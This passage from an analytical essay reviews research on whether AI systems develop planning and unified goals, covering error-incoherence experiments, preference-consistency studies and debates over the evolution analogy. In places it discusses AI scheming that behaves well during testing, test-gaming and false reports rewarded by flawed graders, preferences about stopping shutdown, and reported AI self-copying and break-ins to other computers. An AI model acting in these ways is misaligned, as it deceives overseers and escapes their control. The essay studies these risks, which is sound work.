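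The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less variable on easy questions, but on the hardest questions variance made up a larger share of their errors, though this trend was noisy. Total error fell with size throughout.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network learned to predict the program's next step, then had to approach the lowest point by following its own predictions. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, every training example came from a program with the same objective, so the networks had no other goal to learn. A critic observed that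 the smaller networks' bias reflected a lack of ability rather than a different aim.

The experiments date from the summer of 2025, so they don't show whether the same patterns hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### The dispute over error incoherence

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". A model's answers may vary because it is guessing, even if it has no conflicting goals. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a model that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 and fails in a different way each time would have a high error incoherence, though it pursues its target very effectively. The measure also doesn't account for useful variety, such as a poker player's bluffs.

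One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team also conceded that parts of its first summary overstated the implications for AI safety. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues use "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

Another objection was that AI companies are training models to complete long projects, which requires them to stay on course. The researchers replied that this training reduces total error but does not directly affect how much of the remaining error is bias and how much is variance. They wanted to know how a capable model fails when it does fail. If its failures vary between attempts, its copies are less likely to work together towards the same unwanted outcome.

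The researchers also argued that a schemer fits their framework, because it would consistently cause an outcome that nobody intended. But a schemer that behaves well during testing would add no bias to the measurements. Its few errors could all be ordinary mistakes, which would make it seem harmless and incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues also exclude flawed rewards from their main conclusion. They believe their tasks had well-chosen targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, better training will reduce the variance and leave a model that reliably does what earned the reward. They expect bias to outweigh variance in that case. This bias would include the exaggeration and test-gaming that imperfect graders encourage.

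### Consistency in stated preferences

Another group of studies asks language models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked about each pair 20 times, half the time in each order. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, using the formula

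probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility fluctuates, and Φ converts the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. If the average utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, and σ is 1 for both, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better. It correctly predicted 92% of the GPT-4o choices that the researchers had left out when fitting it, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, the chance that three randomly selected outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires.

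In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They took 100 of these outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. One outcome was that a person is happy for ten minutes, and its versions ranged from a flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives. A consistent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as it improves.

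The models ranked the versions correctly 97.3% of the time, but when they chose between each version and a fixed alternative, their choices followed that ranking in only 59.5% of cases on average. In an example from the online summary of *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. Twice, the model became less likely to choose the person's happiness when that happiness was greater.

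Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning also improved the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super but made those of GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

The test is strict, because one small drop across the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the models' choices still moved in the right direction overall. The test can also be too lenient, since a model passes if it makes the same choice every time, regardless of the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, responded to the improvements less than the other models. The results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because three outcomes picked at random from 500 usually differ a lot, whereas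 neighbouring versions of one outcome differ only slightly. Capable models may rank very different outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about fine distinctions.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models and found that inconsistencies in the models' preferences were generally too large and too regular to be random noise around a single ranking. In one task, the models had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

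A mixture of several consistent rankings, like those of the company directors whose votes formed a cycle, often predicted the choices better. On the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS-20B behaved as if it had about four rankings and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. When asked which of two jokes was funnier, Gemma 4 31B seemed to have about three.

These rankings need not represent conflicting wants. Some models also seemed to have several rankings of American cities by population, a question with a right answer, and OLMo 3 7B had nearly five. A model that is unsure of the facts might rely on different cues at different times. Chawla and colleagues present the mixture as a way to predict answers and make no claim about what happens inside the models.

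### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a consistent ranking might not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured the preferences of seven models and found them highly consistent. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low.

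Blind judges preferred the work done for the outcome the model ranked higher 51.2% of the time, close to chance. The models could have done better, because judges preferred what they wrote after an explicit appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. The models did worse work when the outcome was plainly harmful. The prospect of a consequence can therefore change how well a model writes, but the model's ranking of ordinary outcomes did not.

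A conscientious translator who preferred one of two charities would also do equally good work for both, so the result does not show that the stated preferences are meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more often chose the highest-utility outcome when answering open-ended questions. A model's preferences may affect what it chooses without affecting how hard it works.

### Which coherence each study measured

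| Study | What counted as coherent | How it changed with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein's survey | Behaviour that raters thought served consistent goals | Fell as judged intelligence rose |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors that were the same on every attempt | Mixed effects of size |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Stated choices that fitted one ranking | Rose |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Stated choices that stayed in order as an option improved | No steady change with size |
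| Chawla and colleagues | Inconsistencies no larger than noise around one ranking would produce | Not tested |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Stated preferences that also affected the quality of work | Not tested |

A direct test of the unity claim would let agents trade speed against the risk of damage in several kinds of work, such as managing files, booking travel and running laboratory equipment. If the claim is right, the amount of risk an agent accepts for each hour saved should vary less across these kinds of work in more capable agents.

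## How far evolution is evidence about machine learning

Many predictions about what machine learning will produce rest on an inference from evolution:

1. Natural selection optimized strongly for competence.
2. It produced a certain kind of mind.
3. Training resembles natural selection in whatever ways led to that result.
4. So strong training will tend to produce the same kind of mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this inference to argue that training produces planning. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare prehistoric people who pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe with people who lazed around looking at the water. The first group did better in evolutionary terms, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it "wasn't a fluke" that humans have many desires and pursue them doggedly. Sceptics use the same inference but note that most animals get by on drives, habits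 and heuristics, so they expect training to produce those.

Each side cites the evolutionary evidence that suits it, but neither side's evidence supports the claim that evolution produces unified agents. Humans have many wants, and bees, jays and worms have all made inconsistent choices. Even some critics of the analogy overstate how unified animals are. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry contrasts the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems with the drives of evolved creatures, which supposedly stay the same in every context. But moving a rat to a different box can make a habitual action goal-directed again.

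Most of the dispute is about whether training resembles evolution closely enough for evolution to be evidence about trained systems. The table lists six differences between the two processes and how each should make trained systems differ from animals.

| Difference | Planning | Unity |
|---|---|---|
| Training adjusts a network directly, while evolution changes genomes that build learning brains | Unclear | More likely |
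| Networks can use far more energy and time | More likely | Slightly more likely |
| Networks need not keep themselves alive | Little effect | Less likely |
| Language models learn from text by goal-directed people | More likely | Less likely |
| Training can cover many more kinds of task | More likely | Depends on how varied the scoring is |
| Developers choose which models to keep | More likely if customers want long projects done | Depends on what developers reward |

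### Genomes and weights

Evolution changes genomes, and each genome builds a brain that learns for a lifetime. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network itself, and each step starts from the result of the last.

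Pope was arguing against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human capabilities did, while safety methods stop working. In Pope's account, humans leapt ahead because culture let them pass on what they had learned. Even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI training does not discard learning on that scale, so preserving more of it could not cause a similar leap.

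*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares mathematical models of adaptation. If learning is effective enough, populations that inherit learned improvements adapt faster than populations that rely on selection alone. Agents that also generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still. But the model represents a behaviour only as a probability of choosing one of two actions. The result is about the speed of optimization, and it holds whether a planner or a heuristic sets that probability.

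The difference between genomes and weights also weakens the argument from contraception. People today learned their values in the modern environment, not in the ancestral one, so Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as the products of two separate training runs. On this view, the difference in their behaviour is poor evidence about how one trained network will behave when its surroundings change.

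Evolution may also have been unable to give people a single overriding goal. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably make adults want something as abstract as genetic fitness in every environment. Hubinger and colleagues made the related point that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from anything they sensed, whereas food and pain affect the senses directly. A language model already has concepts of reward and of its developers' intentions, and training could strengthen a motive aimed at either. The fact that humans lack a single overriding goal is therefore only weak evidence that training will not produce one.

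It is hard to predict whether machine learning favours planning more or less than evolution did. A genome is too small to store a response to every situation, which favours compact, general mechanisms such as learning and search. A network with hundreds of billions of weights has more room for heuristics. But gradient descent can also improve a planner directly, while evolution can only do so through genes that build a better one.

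In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) proposes a different comparison. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained system, so the engineers take the place of evolution. Byrnes expects engineers to keep designing learning algorithms by hand, because automated search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run, so testing millions of them would require an enormous amount of computation.

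Automated search has since taken over some of this design work. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes. Still, Byrnes's comparison with human learning fits the training of a single network better than the comparison with evolution does. Billions of human lives also provide evidence, although people all start with similar reward systems. People learn to plan but have several wants that often conflict, so human learning supports the planning claim better than the unity claim.

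### Energy, tasks and survival

Computers face looser limits on energy and time than brains do. According to Lo and Zhao, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours in September 2026 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. They spent another 17 hours on a proof that a computer could check.

Cheap computation favours planning, as the cost–benefit theory predicts. It may also make choices slightly more consistent, since animals are inconsistent partly because their nerve cells have limited capacity. But customers still pay for computation and dislike waiting, so heuristics keep some of their advantage.

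Training can also include longer and more varied tasks than an animal faces. This too favours planning, but according to the behavioral selection model, it favours a single general motive only if the scoring is also varied.

In *The Resource Frame* (January 2026, a revision of the November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*), Drexler emphasizes survival as a difference between evolution and machine learning. Organisms that fail to maintain themselves leave no descendants, so all of an organism's abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training keeps whatever weights do well on the tasks. A network with no tendency to preserve itself is at no disadvantage, because people store and copy it. Developers can also start a model for one task and then shut it down, or combine dozens of models that have no lasting identity as a group. Drexler therefore expects AI systems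 to apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task, without acquiring a basic drive to survive.

This difference has little effect on planning, because a program can plan a route without trying to stay in existence, but it matters more for unity. An animal has one body and one life for everything it does, so an inconsistent trade-off between feeding and hiding can leave it with fewer offspring. A model that writes code in one conversation and books travel in another rarely has to trade one task against the other, so training puts little pressure on it to weigh them consistently.

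Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is uneven. People who think dangerous autonomous agents are inevitable have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become one, whereas a single safe design would refute their claim. This is a good reply to a claim of inevitability, but the planning and unity claims are about what optimization tends to produce, so one exception would not refute either. Drexler accepts that particular training methods could produce systems that pursue goals or try to preserve themselves.

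### Learning from human text

Language models learn from text written by people who make plans, seek power and want to stay alive. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel" and accepts that it can lead to harmful behaviour. But imitated behaviour, unlike basic drives, should depend on context and be easier for developers to change.

Boudry argues that a language model only appears to deceive, because a deceptive animal gains something for itself or its genes, whereas a released model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. But the outcome definition of goal-directed action does not require such a gain. A model meets that definition if it makes a false statement because it predicts that doing so will lead to a result it currently values. Fooling people can also affect the model itself, since a grader who rewards a false report during training makes the model more likely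 to produce similar ones.

Human text contains many plans and the reasoning behind them, so it should make planning easier to learn. But it comes from millions of people with conflicting aims, so it is a poor source of one consistent set of goals. Language models are weaker evidence for the planning claim, since they may plan partly because they learned from the writing of people who plan. The Sokoban network is better evidence because it was not trained on text.

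### Domestication and competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. He expects companies and governments to compete by adopting the most effective agents, and he expects this competition to favor deception and power-seeking, as it has in evolution. These agents need not pursue one aim to the extreme, because doing so can reduce an agent's fitness.

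In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical biological case, offspring inherit small random changes from their parents, and nobody chooses which offspring survive. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rival companies and decide which models to release.

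Boudry and Friederich consider this last difference the most important, and compare AI development with domestication. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders made many breeds gentle by killing aggressive dogs or not breeding from them. Hendrycks's evidence for selfishness comes from blind selection, whereas humans still control which AI systems get copied.

Domesticated animals can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers, Boudry (2025) adds that cattle and pigs still have an instinct for self-preservation after thousands of years of breeding. Language models have no wild ancestors from which to inherit this instinct, but they learn from text written by people who have it.

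Competition might make developers careless about what they select. Boudry and Friederich reply that competitive industries such as aviation and nuclear power became safer because customers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI has more uses than a reactor, can fail in more ways, and is harder for engineers to understand. But breeders practiced selection for millennia without understanding inheritance, and they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

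In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeding can also go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders had the same limitation. But a rare flaw in a dog might lead to a bite rather than a catastrophe, and dogs do not recognize tests or hide their motives during them.

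Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide selfish motives from its developers, so selection for deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's argument, but the motive could come from flawed rewards or human text instead.

Lo and Zhao calculate what happens when agents improve themselves by the wrong measure. As in Brennan and colleagues' model of task completion and conduct, a population grows fastest if the share choosing an action, f, equals the chance that the action succeeds, p. Otherwise it loses growth in each generation:

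loss = p × ln(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.8, but the agents evaluate themselves against a target of 0.5. As f approaches 0.5, the loss approaches 0.19, so the population multiplies by about 18% less per generation than it could. Testing more variants gets the agents to the wrong target sooner. Natural selection can correct the error because it acts on actual results, but this may take a long time.

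If humans stay in control, the result depends mostly on what developers reward. Companies want agents that can finish long projects, which favours planning. They also want agents that respect limits. Whether these demands lead to one consistent set of goals depends on how graders handle conflicts between them.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral" by reproducing without human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. Evolution also requires the copies to vary in ways that their own copies inherit. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to need controls. Feral AI would probably evolve to spread, but it could do so without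 planning or consistent goals, as viruses do.

### One history of life

Even if training closely resembled evolution, the history of life would be a small sample, because all known life shares a common ancestor and its millions of species are not independent trials. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that selection for efficiency or robustness can reorganize a nervous system, which then changes what kinds of cognition can evolve next. The number of species that plan therefore depends partly on which nervous systems they inherited.

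Humans also could not have observed a history in which nothing like them evolved. Whether creatures able to study evolution appear on one in ten planets with life or one in a million, everyone who asks how often this happens lives on a planet where it did. The existence of humans is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right. Some philosophers disagree because they count their own existence as evidence for whichever hypothesis predicts more observers.

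This bias affects the evidence from human planning most. It may also affect the evidence from rats, because human planning probably built on abilities that early mammals already had. It hardly affects the evidence from the spider *Portia*, because humans could have evolved without the spider. The bias also doesn't explain why human wants conflict, since people with one consistent goal could presumably have studied evolution too. Human inconsistency is therefore less biased evidence about whether goals are unified, though it comes from a single species.

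### Possible and likely results

Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop, because AI training lacks the mechanism behind the human leap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would reasonably have expected something different from AI, so what actually happened must count as evidence too.

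Mowshowitz is right that evolution provides some evidence, but it may be weak. Suppose someone thinks the planning claim is 50% likely before considering evolution. If they judge the evolutionary record to be 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, their confidence should rise to 60%. If they judge it to be ten times as likely, their confidence should rise to 91%. The differences between evolution and machine learning, and the shared ancestry of all known life, are good reasons to prefer a figure closer to 1.5 than to ten.

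Direct evidence about AI should also count for more than the analogy with evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using the analogy to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars, which makes little sense once there is information about the war itself. On this view, the analogy may have been useful in 2005, but researchers can now study trained systems directly.

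Evolution is a single case, but one case is enough to prove that an optimizer with no foresight can produce planners, and that those planners can have wants that conflict and aims that differ from the measure they were selected on. It also proves that creatures that show little sign of planning can survive strong selection for hundreds of millions of years. But evolution is only weak evidence that training is likely to produce any of these results, because the likelihood depends on the tasks, rewards and amount of computing power that developers choose.
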